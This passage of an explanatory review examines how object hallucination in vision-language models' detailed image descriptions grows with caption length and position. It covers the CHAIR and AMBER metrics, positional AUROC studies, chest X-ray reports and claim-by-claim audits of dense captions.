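# Growth of hallucination with length in detailed image descriptions

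## How a model writes an image description and how its errors are counted

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that receives an image as well as text and answers in text. People use VLMs to caption photographs, answer questions about charts and scans, and describe surroundings to people with impaired sight. When asked for a detailed description, a VLM often mentions an object that is not in the picture, such as a bench in an empty street. Researchers call this a hallucinated object. Longer descriptions tend to contain more hallucinated objects, and these objects tend to appear late in the text.

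The usual explanation is that as the model writes, it relies less on the image and more on language patterns. Whether that is right depends partly on how the model generates text and partly on what the published error rates count, because "hallucination grows with length" can mean several different things.

### From picture to text

*Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the typical design as a vision encoder, a projector and a large language model. The vision encoder cuts the picture into small square patches and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The encoder's layers mix information between patches, so each vector also includes some information about its patch's surroundings. The projector converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023),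 the paper that introduced the open model LLaVA, did this by multiplying each image vector by a single matrix, which gives a vector of the same length as a word vector. The converted vectors, called image tokens, enter the language model in one sequence with the text tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

LLaVA-1.5, a successor still used in much hallucination research, takes pictures at 336 by 336 pixels. *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) reports that its encoder divides each picture into a grid of 24 by 24 patches, which gives 576 tokens. In newer models, the number of tokens varies with the picture's size. Qwen3-VL, an open model family from Alibaba, uses a connecting network that merges each two-by-two block of image vectors into one token (Qwen, 2025). *VTCBench* (2025) gives the token count as height times width divided by 16 × 16 × 4, so an 896 by 896 picture becomes 784 tokens. In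 both designs, the number of image tokens stays fixed while the model writes, and each new word adds to the text tokens.

The language model produces its description one token at a time. At each step it computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next, given the image tokens, the prompt and all the text so far:

p(next token | image, prompt, earlier words)

The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) distinguishes two ways of picking. Sampling draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which is convenient for experiments because the same picture and prompt give the same description, apart from rounding effects in the hardware.

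The model's vocabulary includes an end-of-sequence (EOS) token, which it can choose at any step to end the text. Under greedy decoding, the description ends at the first step where EOS is the most probable token. If that never happens, the text stops at a limit set by the experimenter, such as the 512 tokens allowed in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026). This process never checks a finished sentence against the image or revises it. If the model writes "fork" when the image contains no fork, the word stays in the text that the model uses to predict every later word.

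Attention lets each new token draw on the tokens before it. In each layer, the model compares a vector for the current position (the query, q) with a vector for each earlier token (the key, k), which gives each earlier token a score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, called attention weights. Xing and colleagues give the formula as softmax(q·k/√d), where d is the number of entries in each vector. The layer passes on a mixture of information from the earlier tokens, each in proportion to its weight. Because the weights have a fixed sum, more weight on the text means less on the image. The total weight on the image tokens is a simple but contested measure of how much the model is using the image.

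The language prior is what the model would predict next from the text alone, without the image. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a captioning model wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" for an image with no fork. The researchers had trained two other models for comparison. One predicted objects from the image alone, and its predictions were bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table. The other predicted the next word from the preceding words alone, and its predictions were fork, spoon and bowl. This suggests that the mistake came from the language prior. Rohrbach and colleagues found that captioning models that hallucinated more also tended to make more mistakes of this kind. Those models were small recurrent networks that wrote one sentence per image, so the finding may not carry over to a modern VLM writing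 a paragraph.

### Three kinds of error in one caption

Suppose a photograph shows a man throwing a yellow frisbee to a dog. A bicycle leans against a parked car behind them, and an empty bench stands on the far side of the lawn. A model describes it like this:

"A man throws a red frisbee to a dog. The dog jumps for the frisbee, and a backpack lies on a bench next to the man."

The image contains no backpack, so mentioning one is an object hallucination. The frisbee is there, but the description gets its colour wrong, which is an attribute hallucination. The bench is there too, but it is far from the man, so "next to" is a relation hallucination.

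Benchmarks define attributes and relations somewhat differently. *AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 1,004 annotated images, counts an object's state, number and action as attributes. Its test for relations covers only whether two objects are in direct contact, which is narrower than the everyday meaning of the word.

Most of the evidence on length concerns objects, mainly because they are the easiest to check automatically. The two standard object counts would not count the red frisbee or the misplaced bench as errors.

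### CHAIR, AMBER and the sums behind them

Rohrbach and colleagues introduced the older of these counts, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). It works on pictures from COCO, a large collection of annotated photographs, and recognises 80 categories of object. The scoring program splits the caption into words, makes each word singular and looks it up in a list of synonyms, so that "player" counts as "person". It then checks each category it finds against a reference set for the picture, which combines annotators' labels for outlined objects with the objects named in human-written captions.

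Two rates come out of this:

- CHAIRi is the number of hallucinated object mentions divided by the number of all object mentions.
- CHAIRs is the number of captions with at least one hallucinated object divided by the number of all captions. (In 2018 a caption was a single sentence, hence the s.)

Both rates cover only what the model wrote. To measure what it left out, researchers use recall, also called coverage, which is the share of the objects in the image that the description mentions. Precision is the share of what the description mentions that is actually in the image. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is high only when both are high.

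AMBER has its own versions of these scores. It extracts the nouns from a description and keeps those that appear anywhere in the benchmark's list of annotated objects. AMBER's CHAIR is the share of these nouns that name objects not in the picture, Cover is the share of the picture's annotated objects that the description mentions, and Hal marks whether the description has any hallucinated object. Wang and colleagues calculate the scores for each description and then average them, so a description with two objects counts as much as one with twenty. CHAIRi is usually calculated over all mentions in all captions together.

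The frisbee caption contains eight object mentions: man, frisbee, dog, dog, frisbee, backpack, bench and man. They cover five distinct objects, one of which, the backpack, is wrong. The reference set has six objects: person, dog, frisbee, bench, car and bicycle. The AMBER rows use the same six, as if AMBER's annotators had listed them.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CHAIRi | 1 wrong mention out of 8 | 12.5% |
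| CHAIRs | 1 caption with an error out of 1 | 100% |
| Recall | 4 objects found out of 6 | 66.7% |
| Precision, by mention | 7 out of 8 | 87.5% |
| Precision, by distinct object | 4 out of 5 | 80% |
| F1, by mention | from 87.5% and 66.7% | 75.7% |
| F1, by distinct object | from 80% and 66.7% | 72.7% |
| AMBER CHAIR | 1 wrong mention out of 8 | 12.5% |
| AMBER Cover | 4 objects found out of 6 | 66.7% |

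Papers differ in how they calculate precision. *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026) uses 1 − CHAIRi, which counts by mention. Lee prefers to count distinct objects and shows that the choice can change which model scores higher. RLAIF-V is a version of LLaVA-1.5 trained further to reduce hallucination. Its F1 is 1.8 points above the original model's when counted by distinct object (just short of statistical significance), but 2.9 points below when counted by mention.

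Scores from the COCO and AMBER benchmarks are not comparable, because the two use different pictures and object lists. In Lee's tests, the same LLaVA-1.5 model had a CHAIRi of 14.4 percent and a recall of 80.5 percent on COCO, but a CHAIR of 7.5 percent and a Cover of 51.8 percent on AMBER.

### Where CHAIR goes wrong

CHAIR is cheap and repeatable, and most of the older results on length rest on it. It has some well-known defects.

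CHAIR counts only objects in COCO's categories, so a description can invent a candle, a chimney or a waterfall without affecting the score. *OVFact* (2025) points out that a caption can mention many things and still give CHAIR nothing to count if they all fall outside the COCO vocabulary. This matters more for long descriptions, which have room for the less common objects that the list leaves out. It is hard to guess which way this biases the score, because models could make errors more or less often on unlisted objects than on listed ones.

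Another problem with matching by words is that the program cannot use context, so it counts "orange" as a fruit even where it is a colour. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) removed that word from their main analysis for this reason in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*. *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) proposes a variant that uses numerical representations to compare the meanings of whole noun phrases. It looks for a match among the objects in the picture before trying others, so a loosely worded but correct phrase is less likely to count as an error.

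The reference set can be wrong too. Rohrbach and colleagues found that COCO's annotators had outlined dining tables but no coffee tables or side tables, while people writing captions call all of these "table". Caption writers also often leave objects out. When the program used either source alone, it counted some correct mentions as hallucinations, which inflated the measured rate. Some of these false errors presumably remain when it uses both.

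The defect in CHAIRi that matters most for length is that it counts every repeated mention of an object. Among the models that Lee tested on COCO pictures, 57 to 65 percent of object mentions repeated a category that the same caption had already named. Lee's 500 captions from the original LLaVA-1.5 model contain 3,711 object mentions, of which 534 are hallucinated, for a CHAIRi of 14.4 percent. The captions name about 3.2 distinct objects each, and 26.4 percent of these distinct objects are hallucinated. These figures imply that the model mentions a real object about 2.7 times on average and a hallucinated one about 1.3 times, and the extra mentions of real objects lower CHAIRi.

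### What "grows with length" can mean

The claim that hallucination grows with length may mean that longer descriptions contain more errors in total, that a larger share of them contain at least one error, or that each mention is more likely to be wrong. CHAIRs and Hal measure the share of descriptions with at least one error. CHAIRi is closest to measuring how likely each mention is to be wrong. *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) notes that it can be read as the probability that a generated object is a hallucination.

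These come apart in the simplest possible case. Suppose that every mention has the same chance p of being wrong, no matter how late it comes, and that mentions are independent of each other. A description with n mentions then has n × p errors on average. It is free of errors with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.05:

| Object mentions | Average number of errors | Chance of at least one error | Chance of error per mention |
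|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 23% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 40% | 5% |
| 20 | 1 | 64% | 5% |
| 40 | 2 | 87% | 5% |

A model like this is as accurate on the twentieth object it mentions as on the first, but the share of descriptions with at least one error nearly triples as descriptions go from 5 object mentions to 20.

Real mentions are not independent, and the formula forecasts poorly. Lee's captions average 7.4 mentions each, and with a CHAIRi of 14.4 percent the formula predicts that about 68 percent of the captions contain an error. The actual share, CHAIRs, is 47.2 percent. A backpack wrongly mentioned twice is one mistake, not two, some captions are much longer than others, and errors probably cluster in difficult pictures. Even without independence, adding a sentence to a description never removes an error already in it, so the chance of at least one error can only stay the same or rise.

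Published results show the same divergence. In the AMBER tests of 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4V had a lower CHAIR than Alibaba's Qwen-VL (4.6 against 5.5 percent), but more of its descriptions contained an error (30.7 against 23.6 percent), most likely because it named more things. Its descriptions covered 67.1 percent of the annotated objects, against 49.4 percent for Qwen-VL.

The reverse happens when a method makes descriptions shorter. *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports on VTI, a technique that adjusts a model's internal activity while it writes. VTI cut CHAIRs from 53 to 36 percent, but it also shortened the captions from 96 words to 78 and did not improve CHAIRi. Much of the drop in CHAIRs may therefore come from the shorter length, and shorter captions usually have lower recall.

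So longer descriptions should contain more errors in total, and more of them should contain at least one error, even if the model's use of the image never changes. Only a rising chance of error per mention needs a separate explanation, such as fading attention or a strengthening language prior.

One way to measure that chance is to divide by length. *Dynamic Alignment Compensation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports hallucinated mentions per 100 tokens, either pooled over all captions or averaged caption by caption. This removes the simple effect of length, but the rate also drops when a model adds adjectives. CHAIRi has a similar weakness because it counts repeated mentions. Adding "The man watches the dog" to the frisbee caption contributes two correct mentions and lowers CHAIRi from 12.5 to 10 percent, though the caption still includes the hallucinated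 backpack. A flat CHAIRi could therefore hide a rising error rate among newly named objects. Chen and colleagues avoid this by scoring only the first mention of each object. They record its token position (how many tokens into the description it comes) and in some analyses divide this by the description's total length.

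## Hallucinated objects by caption length and by position

The simplest evidence that hallucination grows with length comes from counting errors in captions as models normally write them. Some researchers compare short captions with long ones, and others compare the beginning of a caption with its end. Nearly all of these counts show more errors with more text, but they measure different kinds of growth and don't show what causes it.

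### Short and long captions

Wang, Zhou and colleagues ran an early test on three open models in *Evaluation and Analysis of Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023). On average, the models hallucinated least when the prompt was "Generate a caption for this image", which also produced fairly short answers. To test length separately, the researchers gave one of the models, mPLUG-Owl, the prompt "Describe this image" and changed only the maximum number of tokens. The share of answers containing a hallucination was 33.1 percent with a limit of 128 tokens, 35.7 percent at 256, 35.9 percent at 512 and 37.0 percent at 1,024.

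This growth is in the share of descriptions with at least one error, and the evidence for it is weak. A length limit shortens only answers that would otherwise exceed it, so actual lengths probably changed much less than eightfold. The scoring was also poor. Wang and colleagues trained a language model to judge each answer by comparing it with human-written captions of the same picture. On mPLUG-Owl answers that people had already labelled, the trained model flagged 43 percent of those with a hallucination and 35 percent of those without one. The four-point rise may therefore partly reflect how this model scores longer answers rather than a real increase in hallucination.

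Wei, Wang and colleagues, in *Toward a Stable, Fair, and Comprehensive Evaluation of Object Hallucination*, carried out a much larger test in 2024. They gave 12 models 25 different instructions to describe the same 256 COCO pictures. Some instructions produced only a short phrase, while others produced around 100 words. For each model and instruction, they calculated the average length of the 256 descriptions and their CHAIRi and CHAIRs. This gave 25 points per model, through which they fitted a straight line:

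hallucination rate = α + β × length in words

The slope β is the number of percentage points each extra word adds. All 12 models had a positive slope on both measures. The correlation between length and CHAIRi ranged from 0.75 for Google's Gemini-Pro-Vision to 0.99 for mPLUG-Owl2, and the correlation with CHAIRs was at least 0.91 for every model. The table gives the fitted values for half the models.

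| Model | CHAIRi slope (points per word) | CHAIRi at 20 words | CHAIRi at 80 words | CHAIRs at 20 words | CHAIRs at 80 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro-Vision | 0.046 | 4.3% | 7.1% | 8.0% | 21.8% |
| LLaVA | 0.054 | 7.2% | 10.5% | 14.5% | 32.0% |
| Qwen-VL | 0.096 | 3.4% | 9.2% | 6.2% | 33.6% |
| InstructBLIP | 0.138 | 2.4% | 10.6% | 5.6% | 37.5% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 0.174 | 3.9% | 14.3% | 8.2% | 48.6% |
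| Otter | 0.195 | 8.8% | 20.5% | 15.3% | 59.0% |

If the chance of error per mention stayed constant, CHAIRs would still rise with caption length, but CHAIRi would not. The positive CHAIRi slopes therefore show that a larger share of mentions is wrong in longer captions.

CHAIRi is also an average over the whole caption, so a rising line implies an even higher error rate among the mentions in the added text. Suppose a caption has k object mentions per word, and a long caption is a short one with more text at the end. A caption of L words then has k × L mentions and k × L × (α + βL) errors. Dividing the growth in errors by the growth in mentions gives an error rate of α + 2βL for the newest mentions. For InstructBLIP at 80 words, the average is 10.6 percent, but the rate for the newest mentions is about 22 percent. These assumptions are rough because a model given a different instruction writes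 a new caption instead of extending the old one.

Wei and colleagues turned the fitted line into an evaluation method called LeHaCE, which compares models at the same description length and reports the slope as a second score. Comparing at equal length matters because models given the same instruction write captions of very different lengths, and their rankings can change with length. InstructBLIP has a much lower CHAIRi than LLaVA at 20 words, but their fitted lines cross at about 78 words.

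It is less certain that the relation is a straight line. Wei and colleagues fitted straight lines, quadratics and cubics to small sets of instructions, and the straight lines gave the most consistent scores. That is a good reason to use straight lines for evaluation, but it does not show that the relation is linear, because quadratic and cubic curves fitted to between three and eight points tend to be unstable whatever the true shape. The high correlations also describe averages over 256 captions, in which most of the differences between pictures cancel out, so length would predict the errors in a single caption much less well.

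The test used the same pictures for every instruction, so the trend cannot come from longer captions describing busier scenes. Wei and colleagues conclude that instructions affect hallucination only indirectly, through length. The correlations fit that conclusion but do not establish it, because asking for more detail makes the model write more and probably also leads it to describe smaller, less obvious things.

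They repeated the test on NoCaps, photographs they expected to be less familiar to the models, which had typically trained on COCO. Every model had a higher CHAIRi on NoCaps at all four lengths they compared, and nine of the 12 had a steeper CHAIRi slope. Gemini-Pro-Vision, which had the flattest slope on COCO, went from 7.1 percent at 80 words to 20.0 percent. The slope therefore depends on the images as well as the model.

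### Length and errors in chest X-ray reports

Wang and Li (2026) also studied length in descriptions of medical images. In *HalluCXR*, they gave six models 856 chest X-rays with three requests for each: describe all the findings, say whether one particular finding is present, and suggest possible diagnoses. A keyword program compared the 15,408 answers with labels for 12 kinds of finding and counted an answer as hallucinated if it reported an absent finding or left out one that was present.

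Answers with an error averaged 1,297 characters, compared with 402 for answers without one. Length alone predicted errors with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.782, which is the chance that a randomly chosen answer with an error is longer than a randomly chosen answer without one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For individual models, the AUC ranged from 0.712 to 0.908.

Much of this predictive power comes from mixing the three types of request. Answers about one finding were short and usually had far fewer errors than the reports and diagnoses, so pooling all three types makes length look like a better predictor than it is within each type. The AUC was 0.789 for diagnoses, 0.645 for open-ended reports and 0.449 for questions about one finding. Length was only a modest predictor for the open-ended reports, which are the closest match to detailed image descriptions.

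The trend also fails to hold for the shortest answers. When Wang and Li sorted all the answers into five equal groups by length, the error rates from shortest to longest were 59.1, 34.6, 74.7, 92.9 and 97.3 percent. They attribute the high rate in the first group to BiomedCLIP, which picks findings from a fixed list instead of writing text. Its answers are very short, and more than half of its errors are omissions, so the exception is weak evidence about how often models invent findings as they write.

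These results measure the chance that an answer contains at least one error, not whether each additional finding is more likely to be wrong. They also count omissions as errors, which makes them even harder to compare with CHAIR, because a longer report has more room to mention what is in the image.

### Early and late objects in the same caption

Comparing positions within captions comes closer to measuring the chance that any one mention is wrong. Wang and colleagues read some of the longest mPLUG-Owl answers and found that hallucinations tended to come towards the end. The model often began with a short, accurate passage and then added things that were not in the picture. The researchers also found some hallucinations early in answers, and described the pattern as only a trend.

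Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, made this measurable with a relative position score:

position score = position of the object's word ÷ length of the description

In the frisbee caption from the previous section, "frisbee" is word 6 of 26 (counting words instead of tokens) and scores 0.23. The hallucinated "backpack" is word 18 and scores 0.69. Dividing by length puts captions of different lengths on the same scale. The score can also show whether hallucinated objects cluster late in captions, even if every caption is equally long.

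Zhou and colleagues found that hallucinated objects were concentrated near the end of descriptions. They presented this as a distribution, which does not directly give the chance of error at each point. To get that chance, one also needs the distribution of real objects. If h is the overall share of objects that are hallucinated, H(x) is the density of hallucinated objects at position x and R(x) is the density of real ones, then:

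chance of error at x = h × H(x) / (h × H(x) + (1 − h) × R(x))

The chance of error rises towards the end only if hallucinated objects are more concentrated there than real ones. If real objects clustered at the end in the same way, the two densities would be equal everywhere and the chance of error would stay at h.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that errors may accumulate, with the model following the image closely at first and then becoming less accurate because of earlier mistakes and growing uncertainty. They did not test this explanation separately. In their theoretical section, they prove results about two other factors, objects that often occur together and objects that the model names with low confidence. For position, they only cite earlier research on how errors build up in time series. They still use the pattern in LURE, a tool that rewrites finished captions. LURE marks low-confidence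 objects and objects that come after a chosen point in the description, and a second model then replaces or removes them.

The CHAIR counts and the position score cover only objects. In *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2023) collected human labels for a wider range of errors. Their M-HalDetect dataset contains 16,000 descriptions that InstructBLIP wrote for 4,000 COCO pictures. Ten annotators marked stretches of text as accurate, inaccurate, analysis or unsure. The inaccurate label covers wrong attributes and relations as well as objects that are not in the picture. About 30 percent of the text was hallucinated.

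That figure is an overall rate, so it is not evidence that hallucination grows with position. Each label belongs to a particular stretch of text, so the dataset can be used to compare rates by position, but its labelling rules could affect the result. Annotators sometimes skipped opening phrases such as "The image features", and unmarked words counted as accurate by default, which could make the beginnings of descriptions look slightly more accurate than they are. Comments on the mood of a scene, which often come at the end, count as analysis, so the rate near the end would depend on whether a researcher included them in the total.

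*From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026) measures error rates by position, dividing 1,500 LLaVA-1.5 captions into 4,989 claims and applying CHAIR to each.

| Position of the claim | Object mentions that are hallucinated | Claims about objects with at least one hallucinated object |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.12% | 6.67% |
| Second | 6.81% | 10.47% |
| Third | 9.74% | 13.60% |
| Fourth or later | 17.92% | 19.90% |

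The chance of error per mention, shown in the middle column, more than quadruples. The chance that a claim contains at least one error, shown in the last column, roughly triples, but it depends partly on how many objects the claim mentions. The captions average only 3.3 claims each, so the last row comes from captions that were longer than many others. If those captions describe more difficult pictures, part of the increase reflects differences between captions rather than changes within them.

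### How well position alone predicts an error

Chen and colleagues tested whether the tendency of hallucinated objects to cluster late in captions could be used to predict them. They asked six open models to describe 5,000 COCO pictures in detail, with greedy decoding and a limit of 512 tokens. They scored each object only by the token position of its first mention, without using the picture or the caption's content.

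They evaluated it with AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the X-ray tests but on a scale from 0 to 100. Here it is the percent chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated object comes later in its caption than a randomly chosen real object does in its own. In the frisbee caption, for example, the one hallucinated object, the backpack, comes after the man, the frisbee and the dog but before the bench. It is later in three of four comparisons, so the AUROC is 75.

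Chen and colleagues compared token position with seven published detectors that use signals from the model as it generates text. Two use only word probabilities, and the other five also use internal signals, such as attention weights or the vectors for image tokens. The table gives the best of these five for each model. The last column gives the results for token position on Objects365, another collection of labelled photographs.

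| Model | Share of objects hallucinated, COCO | Token position, COCO | Best internal detector, COCO | Token position, Objects365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 26.2% | 88.5 | 89.1 | 75.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 25.1% | 83.4 | 84.0 | 72.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 22.8% | 83.2 | 83.4 | 72.1 |
| InternVL2-8B | 18.3% | 77.0 | 81.0 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20.8% | 73.9 | 79.3 | 56.8 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 15.1% | 72.2 | 80.2 | 56.2 |

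Token position has an average AUROC of 79.7 across the six models on COCO, compared with 81.3 for the best single detector. Some of the detectors partly track position. For the two LLaVA-1.5 models, token position divided by caption length scores 84.6 and 84.7, higher than all seven detectors.

This is evidence that the chance of a newly named object being hallucinated rises over the course of a caption. If that chance were constant, hallucinated and real objects would have the same distribution of positions and the AUROC would be 50. Dividing position by caption length raises the average AUROC slightly, to 80.5, so differences in length between captions do not explain the rising chance of error.

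In addition to AUROC, Chen and colleagues report AUPRC, roughly the share of flagged objects that are hallucinated, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds. Token position averages 45.5 percent on this measure, compared with 21.4 percent for flagging objects at random. Position is useful for ranking risk, but a high AUROC does not mean that most late objects are wrong, and deleting all of them would also remove many correct ones.

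Repeating the COCO test with random sampling and three seeds gave similar trends. So did using another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to remove words that did not refer to objects in the scene, such as "phone" in "phone number". The results changed more with pictures from Objects365, where the average AUROC for token position fell to 66.0 and was not far above chance for Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4. Models also hallucinated more on these pictures, at an average rate of 38.8 percent.

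### Which models the counts cover

The effect is strongest in the older models that much of the research uses, such as LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP. Both have language models from the Vicuna family, and Chen and colleagues note that the late cluster is most pronounced in models of this kind. The effect does not weaken with every new release. Qwen3.5-9B has an AUROC of 78.3 for token position on COCO, more than four points higher than the older Qwen3-VL-8B. InternVL3.5-8B scores 76.3, slightly below its predecessor.

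The models in these position counts are all open, and the largest has about 13 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues chose small models because their computing power was limited, and they caution that the most advanced models may hallucinate at different rates. Commercial models appear only in the comparisons of length. Wei and colleagues tested Gemini-Pro-Vision on everyday photographs, while Wang and Li tested GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash on X-rays. None of these is among the strongest commercial models of December 2026. The position counts therefore don't directly measure how steeply errors rise in those strongest models, or whether errors still cluster late in the caption.

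### Why the order of objects matters

The error rate may rise because later parts of a description cover harder objects, rather than because writing more text makes a model less accurate. People usually describe the main things in a picture first and the small details later, and models may do the same. Small, partly hidden or blurred things are harder to recognise, so a model would make more mistakes when it reached them, even if it still used the image in the same way.

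A made-up example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that a model is wrong 3 percent of the time when it names something prominent and 20 percent of the time when it names a small detail, no matter how much it has already written. Its captions begin with prominent things and gradually move on to details:

| Part of the caption | Prominent things | Small details | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
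| Beginning | 90% | 10% | 4.7% |
| Middle | 60% | 40% | 9.8% |
| End | 20% | 80% | 16.6% |

These error rates are close to those that *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* reports for LLaVA-1.5, but length has no effect in this example. The comparison of instructions by Wei and colleagues has the same problem, because longer captions usually include more details. In ordinary captions, the amount of text already written and the kind of object that comes next change together, so counting errors cannot separate their effects.

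The way CHAIR works is another possible cause. Each picture has a limited number of labelled objects, so every correct first mention leaves fewer to name. Once a caption has named them all, any further category from the list counts as a hallucination. Hallucinations among first mentions could therefore rise late in a caption even if the model guesses no more often than before. This might also help explain why position has a weaker effect on Objects365, if its pictures have more labelled objects left to name, but nobody has tested that in these counts.

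Some evidence suggests that objects mentioned late are harder. Chen and colleagues tried a prompt that asked for the most obvious objects first and smaller background details afterwards. Compared with the ordinary prompt, the AUROC for token position rose in four of the six models, stayed the same in one and fell in one. The largest increases were about three points, for Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4. An increase would be expected if part of the position effect comes from naming obvious things first, but the changes are small.

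*CLOSE* (2026) checks each object in a caption by asking the model separately whether it is in the picture, and rejects objects that score too low. With the same threshold throughout, the method wrongly rejected 5 to 18 percent of the real objects in the first fifth of captions, but 30 to 50 percent of those in the last fifth. The basic check shows the model only the picture and the question, not the caption, so this difference suggests that the later objects are themselves harder to recognise.

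*CLOSE* also finds that models accept hallucinated objects more often when the question includes the caption written so far. For LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, including the caption raised the share of "yes" answers for hallucinated objects by 5.8 to 9.5 percentage points, while the share for real objects changed by at most 2 points. Still, the caption changed the answer to "yes" for only 14 to 24 percent of the hallucinated objects that the models had correctly rejected without it.

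Answers to such questions are an imperfect guide to what a model does while writing. When Wang and colleagues asked mPLUG-Owl about common objects that were absent from the picture, it answered "yes" about 81 percent of the time, but its descriptions mentioned the absent object in only about 9 percent of cases. A more direct test is to change the order in which a model describes objects, for example by asking for the smallest first, and see whether the errors move with the objects. Measuring the rise more precisely also requires longer captions and checks beyond COCO's 80 categories, and with these the error rate does not always rise steadily.

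## Claim-by-claim audits of dense captions

A dense caption is a long description that covers objects, attributes, relations and setting. Because CHAIR checks only the objects, some researchers have audited dense captions one claim or one sentence at a time. In these audits, as in the object counts, errors become more common after the opening, but they do not rise steadily to the end.

### From a human description to labelled sentences

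*Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed audit by position. It starts from a long human-written description of the picture, called the reference. A language model splits the reference into claims, each stating one visual fact. Claims about an object or the general setting have a weight of 1, those about relations and actions 1.5, and those about visual details, such as colour or material, 2.

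A second language model, the verifier, receives the caption and the list of claims, but not the picture. It marks each claim as supported, contradicted or missing. Unless the claim is missing, the verifier also quotes the words in the caption that led to its decision, which ties the claim to a sentence. Each sentence then gets one of three labels:

- Supported, if the verifier quoted it for at least one supported claim.
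- Contradicted, if the verifier quoted it only for contradicted claims.
- Generic, if the verifier did not quote it for any claim.

Suppose the reference for the frisbee picture reads, "A man throws a yellow frisbee to a brown dog. A bicycle leans against a silver car. An empty bench stands far behind them." A model writes an eight-sentence caption, so each quarter of it has two sentences. For brevity, the example leaves out claims that only name an object.

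| Sentence in the caption | Quarter | Matching claim and its weight | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man throws a frisbee to a dog. | First | The man throws a frisbee to the dog (1.5) | Supported |
| The frisbee is red. | First | The frisbee is yellow (2) | Contradicted |
| A bicycle leans against a car. | Second | The bicycle leans against the car (1.5) | Supported |
| A bench stands next to the man. | Second | The bench is far behind the man and the dog (1.5) | Contradicted |
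| A backpack lies on the bench. | Third | The bench is empty (2) | Contradicted |
| The dog is brown. | Third | The dog is brown (2) | Supported |
| The dog wears a blue collar. | Last | None | Generic |
| The scene feels relaxed. | Last | None | Generic |

The claim that the car is silver is missing from the caption. It lowers the caption's coverage but does not belong to any quarter.

In each quarter's rates, a supported or contradicted sentence has the combined weight of the claims that determined its label, and a generic sentence has a weight of 1. The contradicted share of the first quarter is therefore 2 / (1.5 + 2), or 57 percent. The last quarter is entirely generic, even though the collar is in the image.

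### More contradictions in the middle, vaguer endings

Hu and colleagues audited six models on 198 pictures from ImageInWords and DOCCI, two collections with long human descriptions. The table gives the weighted rates in percent.

| Model | Contradicted, first quarter | Second | Third | Last | Generic, first quarter | Generic, last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 44.4 | 52.0 | 51.7 | 41.7 | 7.3 | 21.1 |
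| Qwen3-VL-8B | 37.7 | 46.3 | 42.0 | 41.1 | 10.2 | 22.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 36.4 | 45.3 | 44.9 | 34.6 | 9.4 | 32.4 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 33.9 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 38.3 | 11.4 | 20.4 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 33.0 | 44.6 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 9.7 | 20.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 36.4 | 55.1 | 61.0 | 33.7 | 13.8 | 51.7 |

In every model, the contradicted share is higher in the two middle quarters than in the first, by an average of 10.1 percentage points. The generic share also rises in every model, by an average of 17.8 points from the first quarter to the last. Without LLaVA-1.5, the oldest of the six models, these averages fall to 7.8 and 13.8 points, but both effects are statistically significant in each model. They also remain when every sentence has the same weight.

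Three models (Qwen-Plus, Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5) contradict the reference 2 to 3 points less in the last quarter than in the first. The other three contradict it 3 to 9 points more. Hu and colleagues conclude that models do not simply get worse as they write. Near the end, models often replace concrete statements, both correct and incorrect, with vague sentences.

Larger commercial models also end their descriptions vaguely. On the same pictures, the generic share rose by 0.132 for GPT-5.5 and 0.124 for Gemini-3.1-Pro, close to the increase for Qwen3-VL-8B. Hu and colleagues did not report the middle peak for these two models.

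### How reliable the labels are

The verifier appears to be good at comparing a caption with a list of claims. On 347 claims that the researchers labelled by hand, its chance-corrected agreement with their labels was 0.89, where 1 is perfect. This result does not show that the claims themselves describe the picture well.

To test that, two volunteers compared 150 contradicted sentences with the pictures. They found that 139 were wrong, 3 were right although they conflicted with the reference, and 8 were unclear. Hu and colleagues acknowledge possible bias because the volunteers came from their own circle.

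Hu and colleagues also ran the human references through the same procedure as a control. The contradicted share never exceeded 0.2 percent, and the generic share was 6.6 percent in the first quarter and 5.3 percent in the last. The control is weak because it compares each reference with claims from that same reference. If the writer called a brown dog black, the claim would contain the same mistake and the audit would miss it. The control also can't measure how often one careful writer mentions things that another leaves out. A better test would check one person's description against claims from someone else's.

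The control rules out one technical fault, that the first language model tended to skip the end of a text when extracting claims. If it had, the human references would have generic endings too, and they don't.

### What counts as generic

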